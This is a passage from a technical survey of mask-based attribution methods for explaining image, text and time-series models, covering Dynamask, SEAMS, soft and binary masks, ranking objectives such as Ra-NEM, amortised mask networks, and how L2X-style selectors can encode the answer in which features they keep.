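For time series, the features are measurements at particular times, such as a patient's blood pressure in a given hour. In *Explaining Time Series Predictions with Dynamic Masks*, Crabbé and van der Schaar (2021) replaced each hidden measurement using the same variable at neighbouring times. Their method, Dynamask, can use a blur over time, an average over a window on both sides, or an average over the recent past. A sudden rise in blood pressure then stands out from the values around it. Otherwise, Dynamask mostly follows extremal perturbations, with a preservation objective and a fixed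 mask area.

*Learning Perturbations to Explain Time Series Predictions* (Enguehard, 2023) objects that local averages suit images better than series with long-range patterns. For example, a series might have regular spikes followed by one larger spike, and the model might respond only to the larger one. A regular spike is then unimportant, and its natural replacement is another regular spike. Blurring it instead breaks the pattern, and the resulting change in the output could make the spike look important.

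Enguehard therefore trained a small neural network to produce the replacement r(x) at the same time as the mask:

minimise Σzᵢ + Σ|rᵢ(x)| + L(f(x), f(x_z))

where L measures the change in the model's output. The middle term pulls the replacement towards zero. Without it, the network could simply copy x into r(x), so that the mask could hide everything at no cost. On synthetic data with known important features, reducing the weight of this term from 1 to 0.1 cut the recall score, which measures how many of those features the mask found, from 0.75 to 0.08.

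The main comparison used MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care patients. The model being explained used 48 hours of measurements to predict whether a patient would die in hospital. Enguehard replaced the 20% of measurements that each method ranked highest with either the patient's average over time or zero, then used cross-entropy to measure how much the prediction changed. A higher cross-entropy means a larger change.

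| Replacement used to learn the mask | Tested with the patient's average | Tested with zero |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamask's fixed replacement | 0.097 | 0.106 |
| Zero | 0.116 | 0.305 |
| Learned from past and future values | 0.118 | 0.318 |
| Learned from past values only | 0.122 | 0.344 |

Learned replacements did best, but replacing features with zero did almost as well, so most of the improvement over Dynamask did not come from learning the replacement. Enguehard explains that zero was the average over the whole dataset, because the measurements were normalised. Dynamask used each patient's own average, and many measurements change little during a stay, so it often replaced a value with nearly the same value, as in the black cat problem. Enguehard also dropped Dynamask's area constraint, which may explain part of the improvement.

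Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Time Series via Contrastive and Locally Sparse Perturbations*, argued that zeros and averages give the series an unnatural shape, while blurred and learned replacements can stay so close to the original that they still contain information about the answer. Their method, ContraLSP, trains the replacement to resemble series that differ from the one being explained. They reported that it outperformed earlier methods on synthetic and real data. But such a replacement can contain evidence for a different prediction, so the mask shows what distinguishes this series from the others.

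### Varying the replacement during the search

With a single fixed replacement, an optimiser can find a mask that works only for that replacement. For example, the earlier model outputs 1 when two features are equal. If both features are 1 and the replacement is always 0, hiding both preserves the output, so the preservation objective selects an empty mask. If each hidden feature is instead 0 or 1 at random, the two are equal only half the time. With a size penalty of 0.1 per feature, the objective is −0.5 for the empty mask, −0.4 for keeping one feature and −0.8 for keeping both. The optimiser picks the lowest value and keeps both, which is correct for this model.

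Varying the replacement takes more computation per step, because one random replacement gives a noisy estimate of the average. Schulz and colleagues used ten noisy copies per step. Chang and colleagues got unsatisfactory masks with fewer than four samples per step. Averaging also cannot remove a bias that all the replacements share.

### SEAMS, a worked example

*What Pixels Are Enough?* (Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues, 2026) combines several of these ideas in SEAMS, a preservation method for image models that needs no generator. The user chooses an output g(x) to preserve, such as a class probability or the model's internal summary of the image. SEAMS computes g(x) once from the original image and keeps it as the target.

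The search adjusts a positive number uᵢ for each pixel and a budget α between 0 and 1. It divides the numbers by their mean, multiplies them by α and cuts off anything above 1:

zᵢ = min(1, αuᵢ / mean(u))

With α = 0.5 and four pixels with u = 4, 2, 1, 1, the mask is 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.25. Raising the first u to 12 changes the mask to 1, 0.25, 0.125, 0.125. The mask values share a limited total, so raising one pixel's u can lower the mask values of the others. This pushes most mask values towards 0 or 1. The average mask value can never exceed α.

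SEAMS then combines three versions of the image:

x_z = z·x + d·x_dist + b·x_blur

Here x_dist and x_blur are heavily distorted and heavily blurred copies of the image, d = min(1 − z, α) and b = 1 − z − d. When α = 0.25, a fully hidden pixel becomes 25% distorted copy and 75% blurred copy. SEAMS makes the distorted copy by rotating, stretching and swirling the image, changing its colours and covering parts of it with grey rectangles. The distortion makes the optimiser less likely to rely on colours and textures that survive blurring, while the blur preserves the layout and reduces the artefacts that large gaps can cause.

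Finally, SEAMS minimises

E‖g(A(x_z)) − g(x)‖² + 2α

where A is a random moderate change to the combined image, such as a crop, a small rotation or a colour shift. The first term penalises any departure from the original output, including a higher class probability, and the second favours a small budget. Each of the 2,000 steps uses four new distorted copies and new amounts of blur, so the mask cannot adapt to a single replacement. The search takes about 40 seconds per image.

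However, the variation decreases as the mask shrinks, because α also sets the share of the distorted copy. When SEAMS preserved the class probability of a small vision transformer, the final budget averaged 0.017 over ten images, a value at which a hidden pixel is more than 98% blur.

SEAMS did well against other attribution methods in several tests, but its masks depend heavily on the blur. The table gives the probability of the target class when grey or blur replaces the hidden pixels.

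| Photograph | Grey | Blur |
|---|---|---|
| Spaniel | 0.341 | 0.932 |
| Coucal (a bird) | 0.261 | 1.000 |
| Carousel | 0.967 | 0.968 |
| Average of ten photographs | 0.682 | 0.934 |

For the carousel, the selected pixels are enough with either replacement. For the coucal, they are enough only when the rest of the picture is blurred rather than grey. Trędowicz and colleagues attribute the gap to the coarse context that blur leaves visible rather than to a failure of the search. They caution that a SEAMS mask is sufficient only together with the composite image used to find it. Grey may also lower the score by making the image unusual, so the gap is not an exact measure of how much the blur contributes. Running the model on the fully blurred photograph would be a useful check. If the model recognises the coucal there, the pixels in the mask were not needed.

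## Making the mask trainable and turning it into a ranking

Gradient descent improves a mask through many small changes. At each step, it calculates how a slight increase in each adjustable number would change the objective, then moves all the numbers in the directions that improve it. A binary mask does not allow small changes because each feature is either kept or hidden.

Most methods therefore give each feature an adjustable *importance score* sᵢ, which can be any number, and compute the mask from these scores. Suppose four features have scores of 2, 1, −1 and −2, and the mask keeps the two highest. Raising the third score from −1 to 0 leaves the mask at 1, 1, 0, 0, so the model's input doesn't change and the gradient with respect to that score is zero. When the third score passes 1, the mask jumps to 1, 0, 1, 0, and the gradient is undefined at the jump. The optimiser therefore has no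 gradient information about whether feature 3 would be a better choice than feature 2. *Fast, Differentiable and Sparse Top-k* (Sander et al., 2023) gives this discontinuity as the reason it is difficult to train a network through *top-k* selection, which keeps the k highest values.

### Soft masks from a sigmoid

The simplest remedy is to replace the jump with a smooth curve. The sigmoid function σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)) rises gradually from 0 to 1, so the mask can be

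zᵢ = σ(sᵢ/τ)

where the *temperature* τ controls how gradual the rise is. An L1 cost, which for values between 0 and 1 is the same as the size penalty λΣzᵢ, keeps the mask small. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, describe a version that lowers the temperature from 50 to 0.1 during training. A feature with an importance score of 1 then has a mask value of 0.505 at the start and 0.99995 at the end, so the mask gradually becomes binary.

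Lowering the temperature also limits when the mask can learn. For the same feature, the slope of the mask value is 0.005 at temperature 50, 0.20 at temperature 1 and 0.0005 at temperature 0.1. The optimiser therefore makes most of its choices between features in the middle of training and can hardly reverse them later.

The L1 penalty on a half-kept feature is half that on a fully kept one, so a mask can understate a feature's importance. Suppose a model can recognise an object at half its normal contrast, so that its score is 1 for any mask value of at least 0.5. The mask with the smallest penalty that preserves this score sets the object to 0.5. A reader might conclude that the object was only moderately important, when the model needed it and could still recognise it at half contrast.

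### Exact zeros from a smooth function

The *hard concrete distribution*, which Louizos and colleagues proposed in 2018, closes this loophole by adding random noise and then stretching the result. In the form that Arora and colleagues give, each step draws a random number u between 0 and 1 for every feature and computes

v = σ(s + (1/β) ln(u/(1 − u)))

z = min(1, max(0, 1.2v − 0.1))

where β controls the amount of noise. The stretched value runs from −0.1 to 1.1, and cutting it off at 0 and 1 produces exact zeros and ones. With β = 1, a feature with s = 0 is fully hidden in 8% of draws and fully kept in another 8%. At s = 2, it is fully kept in 40% of draws and fully hidden in 1%. The draws that land in between have a useful gradient, so the importance score can still learn.

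Because some values are exactly zero, the penalty can count the visible features instead of summing how visible they are. A half-kept feature then adds as much to the penalty as a fully kept one. In some versions, the user sets the share of features to hide, and the method automatically adjusts the penalty's weight until the mask hides that share. Arora and colleagues still consider these methods hard to tune and prone to unstable training because of the added penalty term and the approximate gradients.

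### Straight-through gradients

A *straight-through* method runs the model on a binary mask but computes the gradient as if the mask were soft. The model therefore never receives a partly hidden feature, and the optimiser still has a gradient it can use to update the mask.

The straight-through gradient can point in the wrong direction. Suppose the model's score for a mask value z is 2z² − z. Hiding the feature gives a score of 0 and keeping it gives 1, so a preservation mask should keep it. But the slope at z = 0 is −1, so if the feature starts out hidden, the straight-through gradient lowers its importance score and it stays hidden. The slope at z = 0.5 is 1, so a soft mask that starts there moves towards keeping the feature.

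Choosing the mask at random can make the straight-through gradient more accurate on average. If the feature is kept half the time, the slopes at the two ends, −1 and 3, average to 1, which equals the gain from keeping it. The match is exact only because this score is quadratic. For masks that keep a fixed number of randomly chosen features, Wijk, Vinuesa and Azizpour (2025) proved in *Differentiable Top-k* that the straight-through gradient is, on average, a first-order approximation of the true gradient.

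Random masks also remove the need for the model's gradient. In the same example, multiplying the model's score by 2 whenever the feature is kept and by −2 whenever it is hidden gives an average of (2 × 1 − 2 × 0)/2 = 1, again the true gain. This *score-function estimator* needs only the model's outputs, but it is noisy because a single draw gives either 2 or 0, and with many features each draw also mixes their effects. *SFESS* (Wijk, Vinuesa and Azizpour, 2025), by the same researchers, develops such estimators for subsets of a fixed size and finds that they perform about as well as recent methods that use the model's gradient.

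### Drawing k features at random

Several methods choose which features to keep at random, with higher-scoring features more likely to be chosen. The probability of drawing feature i, which has importance score sᵢ, is e^(sᵢ) divided by the sum of e^(sⱼ) over all features j. For scores of 2, 1, −1 and −2, the probabilities are 70%, 26%, 3% and 1%.

The *Gumbel-softmax* is a smooth version of one such draw. It adds random noise to the importance scores and returns weights that gradients can pass through, with one weight close to 1 and most of the others close to 0. To select several features, L2X, a 2018 method by Chen and colleagues, repeats the draw k times and combines the results. The same feature can be drawn more than once, so the mask may contain fewer than k features. Møller and colleagues note that L2X originally used between 4 and 10 draws, and that computation grows in proportion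 to k. Keeping half the pixels of a 224 × 224 photograph would take 25,088 draws.

The *Gumbel top-k trick* needs only one round of noise. It adds −ln(−ln u) to each importance score, with a new random u between 0 and 1 for each feature, and keeps the k highest results. This is equivalent to drawing k features one at a time without replacement, and a single sort is enough for any k. With the four scores above and k = 2, the trick selects features 1 and 2 in 83% of draws. In the other 17%, the model runs on a different pair, which can reveal during training that the current order is wrong. The selection is still binary, so training also needs a straight-through gradient.

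### When a half-hidden feature makes no sense

The choice between soft and binary masks also depends on the kind of input. Partial hiding works for pixels but is awkward for words. A language model converts each word into a list of numbers, so a program can average the lists for "great" and a placeholder. But the average generally matches no word in the vocabulary, so the model has not learned how to respond to it. Møller and colleagues note that partial hiding is not well defined for graphs either.

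For such inputs, a straight-through method has the advantage of running the model only on complete words and complete placeholders. The gradient still comes from the blending formula, so it may be inaccurate, but a mask cannot score well because of the model's response to a meaningless blend. Møller and colleagues tested their binary masks only on images, so the benefit for text remains a prediction.

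Soft masks are easier to justify inside a network, because internal activations already vary continuously and the next layer can process a mixture of two of them. The mixture may still be unusual, as when Schulz and colleagues added noise to activations.

### From one set to a ranking

Even a perfectly trained mask only divides the features into two groups. If it keeps 5% of the pixels, it doesn't show which of them matter most, or which pixels to add next to reach 10%. Small differences between soft mask values don't reliably rank the features either, because the optimiser usually pushes those values towards 0 or 1. A single mask is therefore unsuitable for insertion and deletion curves, which need a complete ranking.

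Training a separate mask for each size, as Fong and colleagues did with extremal perturbations, gives more information but still may not produce a ranking, because a pixel can belong to the 5% mask and be missing from the 10% mask. A ranking requires *nested* masks, meaning that each one contains all the smaller ones.

One way to guarantee that each larger mask contains the smaller ones is to derive all the masks from one list of importance scores. The mask of size k keeps the k features with the highest scores, so increasing k only adds features. The remaining problem is to choose scores that work well at every size.

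### Optimising the insertion curve

Møller and colleagues derive an objective for this directly from the insertion curve. Let q(k) be the model's score when it receives only the k highest-ranked features, with replacements for the rest. For an input with d features, the area under the insertion curve is

area = (q(1) + q(2) + … + q(d))/d

The area is the average of q(k) over k, so it equals the expected value of q(k) when we pick k at random, with every value from 1 to d equally likely. In the earlier example with contributions of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the correct ranking gives q(1) = 0.6, q(2) = 0.9 and q(3) = 1.0, and the average of these three values is the area of 0.83.

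Computing the whole curve for a photograph would take about 50,000 runs of the model, while evaluating it at one random k takes a single run. At each training step, the method draws a new k, keeps the top k features and adjusts the importance scores to reduce the loss, −q(k). The estimate of the area is unbiased, but the gradient is only approximate because it has to pass through a binary selection.

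The objective has no size weight λ because k fixes the mask's size at every step, but the distribution of k takes over part of λ's role. If all values of k are equally likely, only 5% of draws fall within the top 5% of pixels, which readers of a heatmap look at first. Drawing k evenly on a logarithmic scale would raise this share to about 72% for a 224 × 224 pixel photograph. Arora and colleagues, who also train with random sizes, found that the logarithmic scale gave slightly better small sets but a lower area overall.

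Møller and colleagues also argue that maximising the insertion area optimises the deletion area, provided both use the same replacement. This is true of the deletion curve defined by their equation. That curve removes the least important features first, so it passes through the same masked inputs as insertion in the opposite order. The usual deletion curve removes the most important features first and so tests different inputs. In the earlier example of two redundant features, the best possible areas were 1 for insertion and 0.5 for deletion. An objective that only keeps the highest-ranked features does not directly reward finding every redundant copy of the evidence.

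### The Ra-NEM masking algorithm

Ra-NEM, the method that Møller and colleagues built on this objective, trains a mask network to produce the importance scores for any image. The masking step itself does not depend on where the scores come from. It works as follows:

1. Subtract the same number from every importance score to keep the calculation numerically stable. This does not change their order.
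2. Add Gumbel noise to the scores and sort them from highest to lowest.
3. Subtract the highest score that missed the cut, so that the cut-off is at zero, and apply the sigmoid.
4. Set the top k mask values to 1 and the others to 0 for the model's run, but keep the sigmoid values for computing the gradient.
5. Return the mask to the original order of the pixels and fill the hidden ones with zeros, blur or noise, choosing among the three at random.
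6. Run the model and use minus the probability of its original class as the loss.

The table shows four features through steps 2 to 4 with k = 2. It omits step 1, which doesn't affect the later rows.

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance score | 2 | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| After adding noise | 2.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | −1.7 |
| After subtracting 0.2 | 1.9 | 0 | 0.2 | −1.9 |
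| After the sigmoid | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.13 |
| Mask the model receives | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The noise has moved feature 3 ahead of feature 2, so this step tests features 1 and 3 together. If the model does well, the gradient can raise feature 3 relative to the others. The sigmoid is steepest near the cut-off, so training mainly adjusts features that are close to entering or leaving the mask. After training, the ranking comes from the importance scores without noise.

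The importance scores only rank the pixels. If one pixel's score is twice another's, hiding it would not necessarily lower the model's output twice as much. Møller and colleagues therefore leave out tests such as infidelity, which compare the size of an attribution with the size of the change in the output.

### How many values of k to sample

Møller and colleagues also bound the error that comes from sampling. If the model's score lies between 0 and 1, and we test n different random values of k, the probability of missing the true area by more than t is at most

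2 exp(−2nt² / (1 − (n − 1)/d))

For a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, about 185 values are enough to estimate the area to within 0.1 with 95% confidence. The number of pixels d barely affects how many values are needed.

Ra-NEM uses only six values of k per image at each step. For an error of 0.2, the bound with n = 6 is 1.24, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1. The estimate of the area at a single step can therefore be very poor, but training can tolerate this because it combines many steps. In ten passes through 10,000 images, Ra-NEM runs 600,000 masked images through the model.

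Sampling more values of k per step still helps. For ResNet50, the difference between the insertion and deletion areas rose from 0.520 with one value to 0.607 with six and 0.617 with eight. Training took 252, 700 and 967 seconds respectively. Spreading the values across the range of k can also reduce the noise. The appendix to the Ra-NEM paper describes dividing the range into six equal parts and drawing one value from each, so every step includes both small and large masks. The main text describes ordinary random draws instead.

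The bound applies to one fixed ranking. It shows how accurately we can measure the area of that ranking, but not whether gradient descent will find a better one.

### Ensemble Quantile Optimization

In *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, Zhang and McMillan optimise the insertion curve with soft masks, using a separate search for each image. Their method, Ensemble Quantile Optimization, learns five masks that keep 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels. For a target of m pixels, the objective is

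minimise β|Σzᵢ − m| − f(x_z)

where f is the logit of the class. The first term is an area penalty that grows with the distance from the target size in either direction. With β = 0.1, a mask that is 30 pixels too large or too small adds 3 to the objective.

The search begins with the smallest mask and takes 100 gradient steps. It then fixes that mask and learns what to add to make the 30% mask, and so on up to 90%. The additions cannot be negative, so each mask contains the one before it. No mask value can exceed 1. At every step, a new random colour fills the hidden pixels.

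Finally, the method averages the five masks into one map. A pixel that is fully present in all five gets 1. One that first appears in the 50% mask is in three of the five, so it gets 0.6. If the masks were binary, the map would have only six levels, and thousands of pixels would tie. Soft values break most of these ties, but the objective doesn't require small differences between them to be meaningful.

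The area penalty also constrains the mask less than the one in extremal perturbations, which penalised partly hidden pixels as well as a total area that missed the target. Here, the penalty is zero for a mask with a value of 0.1 everywhere, because its average meets the 10% target exactly.

Zhang and McMillan tested several variants on the image classifier VGG16, all with a filter they added on the gradients to keep the network's internal activations close to normal. The L1 variants replace the nested masks with a direct penalty on the mask's size.

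| Variant | Insertion area |
|---|---|
| Five nested masks, β = 0.1 | 0.512 |
| Five nested masks, β = 1 | 0.513 |
| Five nested masks, β = 0.01 | 0.500 |
| Five nested masks, β = 0.001 | 0.339 |
| Three nested masks | 0.509 |
| Nine nested masks | 0.532 |
| L1 cost, weight 0.1 | 0.328 |
| L1 cost, weight 0.01 | 0.464 |
| L1 cost, weight 0.001 | 0.213 |
| Binary masks with a straight-through gradient | 0.128 |

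Changing the weight of the area penalty from 1 to 0.01 makes almost no difference, but raising or lowering the L1 weight tenfold considerably reduces the insertion area. As with extremal perturbations, setting a target size makes the penalty's weight easy to choose. The number of masks has little effect. Binary masks did very badly here, although Ra-NEM trains successfully with them. Ra-NEM adds noise to its selections and learns from thousands of images. Either might explain the difference, but neither paper tests this.

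Without the filter, the method achieves much higher insertion areas, but partly by misleading the network, as a later section explains. It also has the worst deletion area of the methods compared, apart from one tie, so optimising insertion did not also produce a good deletion area here.

### The sigmoid top-k mask

Ensemble Quantile Optimization needs a penalty to control the size of its masks. The *sigmoid top-k* mask has exactly the right total by construction. It adds the same shift c to every importance score before applying the sigmoid:

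zᵢ = σ(sᵢ + c), with c chosen so that Σzᵢ = k

Importance scores of 2, 1, −1 and −2 with a budget of k = 2 need no shift, because the sigmoid values 0.88, 0.73, 0.27 and 0.12 already add up to 2. Other budgets need one:

| Budget k | Shift c | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.69 | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 1.69 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.67 | 0.42 |

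Every mask value rises with the budget, so the masks are nested and the features keep the same order at every size.

No simple formula gives the shift c, but it is easy to find numerically. The total always rises with c, so a program can start with a range that contains the answer and repeatedly halve it. *VisionSelector* (2025), which uses the same operator to choose which parts of an image a multimodal language model should process, halves the range 64 times. Wijk and colleagues ran their version on lists of a million scores.

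Besides being convenient, the formula solves a top-k problem with an added reward for uncertainty, according to Wijk and colleagues. Maximising Σsᵢzᵢ alone, over mask values that add up to k, would give the ordinary binary mask. Adding the entropy −zᵢ ln zᵢ − (1 − zᵢ) ln(1 − zᵢ) for each feature rewards values near 0.5. At the maximum, sᵢ + c = ln(zᵢ/(1 − zᵢ)) for some constant c, which rearranges to zᵢ = σ(sᵢ + c).

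Because the mask values have a fixed total, raising one lowers the others. With a budget of 2, raising the importance score of feature 3 by 0.1 raises its mask value by about 0.013, and lowers the mask value of feature 2 by about 0.006 and those of features 1 and 4 by about 0.003 each. Training therefore raises a feature's importance score only if keeping more of that feature helps the objective more than keeping more of the average feature, where features near the cut-off count most toward the average. With an L1 penalty, each feature is instead compared with the fixed penalty weight λ.

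The mask is still soft, however. With a budget of 1 in the table, feature 1 is only 58% visible, and the other three are slightly visible too. Multiplying the importance scores by 5 would change the values for k = 2 to 0.99995, 0.993, 0.007 and 0.00005, which is nearly binary. Training can produce this effect by spreading the scores out, but it may not do so everywhere. Sander and colleagues designed a different operator that can produce exact zeros while still having a gradient. Struski, Bednarczyk and colleagues (2025) replace the numerical search with an exact formula in *LapSum*, which they report outperforms earlier methods for long lists and large k.

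Arora and colleagues use sigmoid top-k with random budgets to rank the internal components of language models. To test whether soft masks do any harm, they also ran the model on binary masks and used sigmoid top-k only for the gradient. Their main measure is similar to the insertion area but can exceed 1. For whole components, soft masks averaged 2.06 and binary masks 1.96. For the connections between components, binary masks did slightly better, at 6.88 against 6.59. A cruder straight-through method, which passes the gradient directly to the importance scores without a sigmoid, was less reliable. For whole components, it scored 0.25 on two of the 12 combinations of task and model, about as well as a random order.

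### When no single ranking is best at every size

All of these methods produce one ranking for all sizes. Møller and colleagues proved that maximising the insertion area gives the best possible set of every size if the model satisfies *monotonicity*, meaning that the best set of n features always lies inside the best set of n + 1. No ranking can do better at size n than the best set of that size. If the best sets are nested, a ranking that adds features in the order they join those sets matches the best set at every size. That ranking has the highest possible area, and any ranking that did worse at some size would have a smaller area.

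Monotonicity holds when the model adds up separate contributions from its features, but it can fail when features interact. Suppose a sentiment classifier is given a review containing "fine", "not" and "bad". "Fine" alone gives a positive score of 0.6. "Not" and "bad" each score 0 alone but 1 together. Adding just one of them to "fine" leaves the score at 0.6, and all three words score 1. The best single word is "fine", but the best pair is "not" and "bad", which doesn't include "fine".

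| Ranking | One word | Two words | Three words | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fine, not, bad | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.73 |
| not, bad, fine | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Best set at each size | 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 0.87 |

No ranking can reach 0.87. The ranking with the highest area puts "fine" first, and its top two words score only 0.6, so a reader would not learn that two other words are enough for the full score. The alternative ranking reveals that pair, but its first word achieves nothing on its own.

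Even for the same model, the choice between the two rankings also depends on how often training uses each size. If "fine" alone scored 0.4 instead of 0.6, and adding one other word still made no difference, the area would be 0.60 for the ranking that starts with "fine" and 0.67 for "not, bad, fine", so the second would score higher. But if training drew k = 1 half the time and the other two sizes a quarter of the time each, the averages would be 0.55 and 0.50, and the first would score higher.

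Ensemble Quantile Optimization settles the conflict differently because it builds the masks from the smallest upwards. If each search found the best binary mask available to it, the first would select "fine" and the later ones would have to keep it. The method would then miss the ranking "not, bad, fine" even when that ranking had the higher area.

Møller and colleagues concede that monotonicity is arguably unrealistic for many real models. They argue that Ra-NEM does not need it in practice, because training still optimizes the importance scores so that the top k features preserve the prediction for whichever k is drawn. They add that any method that displays a single heatmap implicitly assumes one feature order for every k, and that the alternative is to report a different map for each k.

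The reply is fair when the ranking is compared with other heatmaps, which have the same limitation. But without monotonicity, the proof no longer guarantees that the top 5% of a ranking is the best 5% of the input. A user who needs the best set of one particular size should train a mask for that size. Comparing that mask's score with the score of the ranking's top features would also show how much is lost by using one ranking for every size.

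Arora and colleagues provide some evidence that using a single ranking may often lose little. For 12 combinations of task and language model, they trained separate masks at six to nine strengths of the size penalty and measured how much of each smaller mask lay inside the larger ones. On average, 97% of the components in a smaller mask were also in the larger one when the masks used a sigmoid with an L1 penalty, and 90% when they used the hard concrete distribution. In the least nested case, the average for neighbouring sizes was 75%. These masks selected whole model components for whole tasks, and masks for individual predictions, which involve thousands of interacting pixels or words, might be less nested. The comparison also used the masks that gradient descent found, which need not be the best ones at each size.

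## Training one network to predict masks without letting it encode the answer

Searching for a mask can take hundreds or thousands of runs of the explained model for each new input. A mask network instead learns from a large set of inputs and then outputs a mask for any new input in one pass. Researchers call this *amortisation* because the training time is spread over all later explanations. SEAMS, for example, needs about 40 seconds per image, while Ra-NEM's mask network trained in 700 seconds. On similar hardware, training the network would take about as long as explaining 18 images with SEAMS.

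The drawback is accuracy. A search can choose the best mask z for each input x, but a network has to find one set of weights θ that works for all of them. If L(x, z) is the objective and m_θ(x) is the network's mask, then

average of L(x, m_θ(x)) ≥ average of the lowest possible L(x, z)

A mask network therefore cannot beat a perfect search, and it may do much worse on unusual inputs. If a classifier usually relies on animals' heads, the network may mark the head even in a rare photograph where the classifier relied on the background. Real searches can also fail, by stopping at a poor mask or fitting the quirks of a single image. A network that learns from thousands of images may avoid some of these failures.

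Training a network to predict masks also creates a problem called *encoding*. The network receives the whole input before selecting which parts to keep, so it can predict the answer itself and signal it through the selection. The severity depends mainly on whether the model that receives the masked input can learn to decode the signal.

### Mask networks for a fixed model

Dabkowski and Gal published an early mask network for image classifiers in 2017. They ran the masked images through the original classifier without changing its weights. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) point out in *Have We Learned to Explain?* that simple replacements for the masked pixels give such a classifier inputs unlike those it was trained on.

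*Explanatory Masks for Neural Network Interpretability* (Phillips, Goh and Hodas, 2019) uses the same arrangement for images, text and molecules. Its mask network receives the internal features of the model being explained and outputs a weight for each part of the input. The weighted input then goes through the whole model again, and training changes only the mask network. On film reviews, the model was 84.7% accurate with the full text and 81.8% with the masked text, so the masks kept most of what it needed. The paper doesn't report how much of each review the masks kept.

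*Finding NEM-U* (Møller, Igel and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to feature extractors, which have no class score to preserve. These models turn an image into a list of numbers for other programs to use. The paper's *Neural Explanation Mask* framework attaches a mask network to a fixed extractor, so the mask and the list of numbers come out at the same time. Its NEM-U version uses a U-Net, a type of network designed for outlining objects in images.

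In an example in *Finding NEM-U*, the masks differed between extractors, which matters because such a network could simply outline the main object, whatever the extractor does. For an extractor trained with labels, the masks focused on an animal's ears and face. For one trained without labels by a method called DINO, they covered all the animals entirely, and for two others they included some of the background.

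The original framework cannot explain one particular output, such as one of several diseases a model looks for. *NEMt* (Møller, Amiri and colleagues, 2025) adds a training objective for a chosen label and a smoothing step that reduces stray marks. It reports that, on lung radiographs and skin images, its explanations fell more within the relevant region and were simpler and sparser than those of existing methods. These measures mostly concern plausibility and readability, so they are weak evidence of faithfulness.

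### DeepFaith

*DeepFaith* (Guo, Ding and colleagues, 2025) trains a network to output attributions rather than masks. The network learns partly from other explanation methods and partly from a faithfulness objective.

To prepare the training data for ImageNet photographs, they ran 14 existing methods on 20,000 images. For each image, they removed near-duplicate explanations and scored the rest on ten measures of faithfulness, including the insertion and deletion areas. They discarded any explanation that fell below a cut-off on even one measure. The network first learns to imitate the remaining explanations. Training then gradually shifts to the faithfulness objective, which maximises the correlation between two quantities across many sets of hidden features:

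- the sum of the attributions of the hidden features
- the change in the explained model's score when they are hidden

Guo and colleagues prove that if some attribution method maximises this correlation for every input and every collection of sets, it is also optimal on all ten measures. They call this optimum a theoretical ground truth for explanations. *Learning for Highly Faithful Explainability* (Guo, Ding and colleagues, 2026), the conference presentation of the same work, states that such a method exists, but the proposition in the paper only assumes that it does.

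Whether such an attribution exists depends on the model. If the score is a sum of separate positive contributions, those contributions give a perfect correlation. But in the earlier model, either "great" or "liked" is enough, so hiding one word changes the score by 0 and hiding both changes it by 1. If we test three sets (no words, "great" alone and both words), a perfect correlation requires "great" to have an attribution of 0. If we test "liked" alone instead of "great" alone, "liked" must have an attribution of 0. When both are 0, the correlation is undefined, so no attribution is optimal for every collection of sets. The theorem therefore gives no ground truth for this model, and networks with interacting features will often have the same problem.

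In experiments on images, text and tables, DeepFaith had the best average rank across the ten measures in all 12 tasks, though it tied with other methods in two of the tasks. Its average rank ranged from 1.8 to 4.4, so other methods often beat it on individual measures. Its training data was selected using the same ten measures, so the experiments tested what the method was designed to improve.

Both parts of the training mattered. The table shows results for DeiT, an image classifier, on eye scans and ImageNet photographs.

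| Training | Eye scans: insertion (high is good) | Eye scans: deletion (low is good) | Photographs: insertion | Photographs: deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both parts | 0.944 | 0.356 | 0.568 | 0.127 |
| Imitation only | 0.913 | 0.463 | 0.501 | 0.185 |
| Faithfulness objective only | 0.763 | 0.830 | 0.552 | 0.380 |

The faithfulness objective did badly on its own because training failed to converge. Once trained, DeepFaith is fast because it runs without the model it explains. But if that model later changes, the explanations will stay the same until DeepFaith is retrained.

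### L2X and INVASE

L2X (Chen and colleagues, 2018) and INVASE (Yoon, Jordon and van der Schaar, 2018) deal differently with the problem of unfamiliar masked inputs. They train a new model, the *predictor*, to work from masked inputs, and they train it together with the mask network, which this literature calls the *selector*. If q(y | x_z) is the probability that the predictor gives to the answer y, the objectives are:

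- L2X: maximise the average of log q(y | x_z), keeping at most k features
- INVASE: maximise the average of log q(y | x_z) − λΣzᵢ

The answer y can be the true label, to explain the data, or the output of an existing model, to explain that model. INVASE uses probabilities from the selector to decide separately whether to keep each feature, so the number of features kept can vary between inputs. It trains the selector with a score-function estimator and reduces the estimator's noise using another predictor that sees the whole input.

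Both objectives reward the selector and predictor for predicting accurately together, even if something other than the values of the selected features makes the prediction possible.

### How the choice of features can carry the answer

Suppose the task is to recognise handwritten digits, and ten pixels in the top-left corner, numbered 0 to 9, are black in every image. The selector could learn to recognise the digit and keep only pixel j when the digit is j, with a special marker replacing all the other pixels. The predictor then only needs to learn that the digit is j when pixel j is unhidden.

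The position of the kept pixel identifies the digit perfectly, even though the pixel is always black and its value contains no information about the digit. At 0.01 per pixel, the size penalty is 0.01 for this mask and 0.20 for a mask that keeps 20 pixels of the actual digit. If both give equally good predictions, the one-pixel mask scores better on the objective despite being useless as an explanation.

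L2X behaved much like this. When Jethani and colleagues allowed it to select one pixel per image, it classified the digits in MNIST, a standard dataset, with 96.0% accuracy. A model that had learned how single pixels relate to the digit was 11.4% accurate on the same selections, close to guessing among ten digits.

They also proved two lemmas about such jointly trained pairs. The first applies when the input fully determines the answer and there are at least as many features as classes. If the penalty rises with the number of features kept, the best selector keeps at most one feature per input. It can keep none for one class and a different feature for each of the others. A mask can also encode uncertainty. In a 784-pixel image, a one-pixel mask has 784 possible positions, enough to give each of the ten digits 78 levels of confidence.

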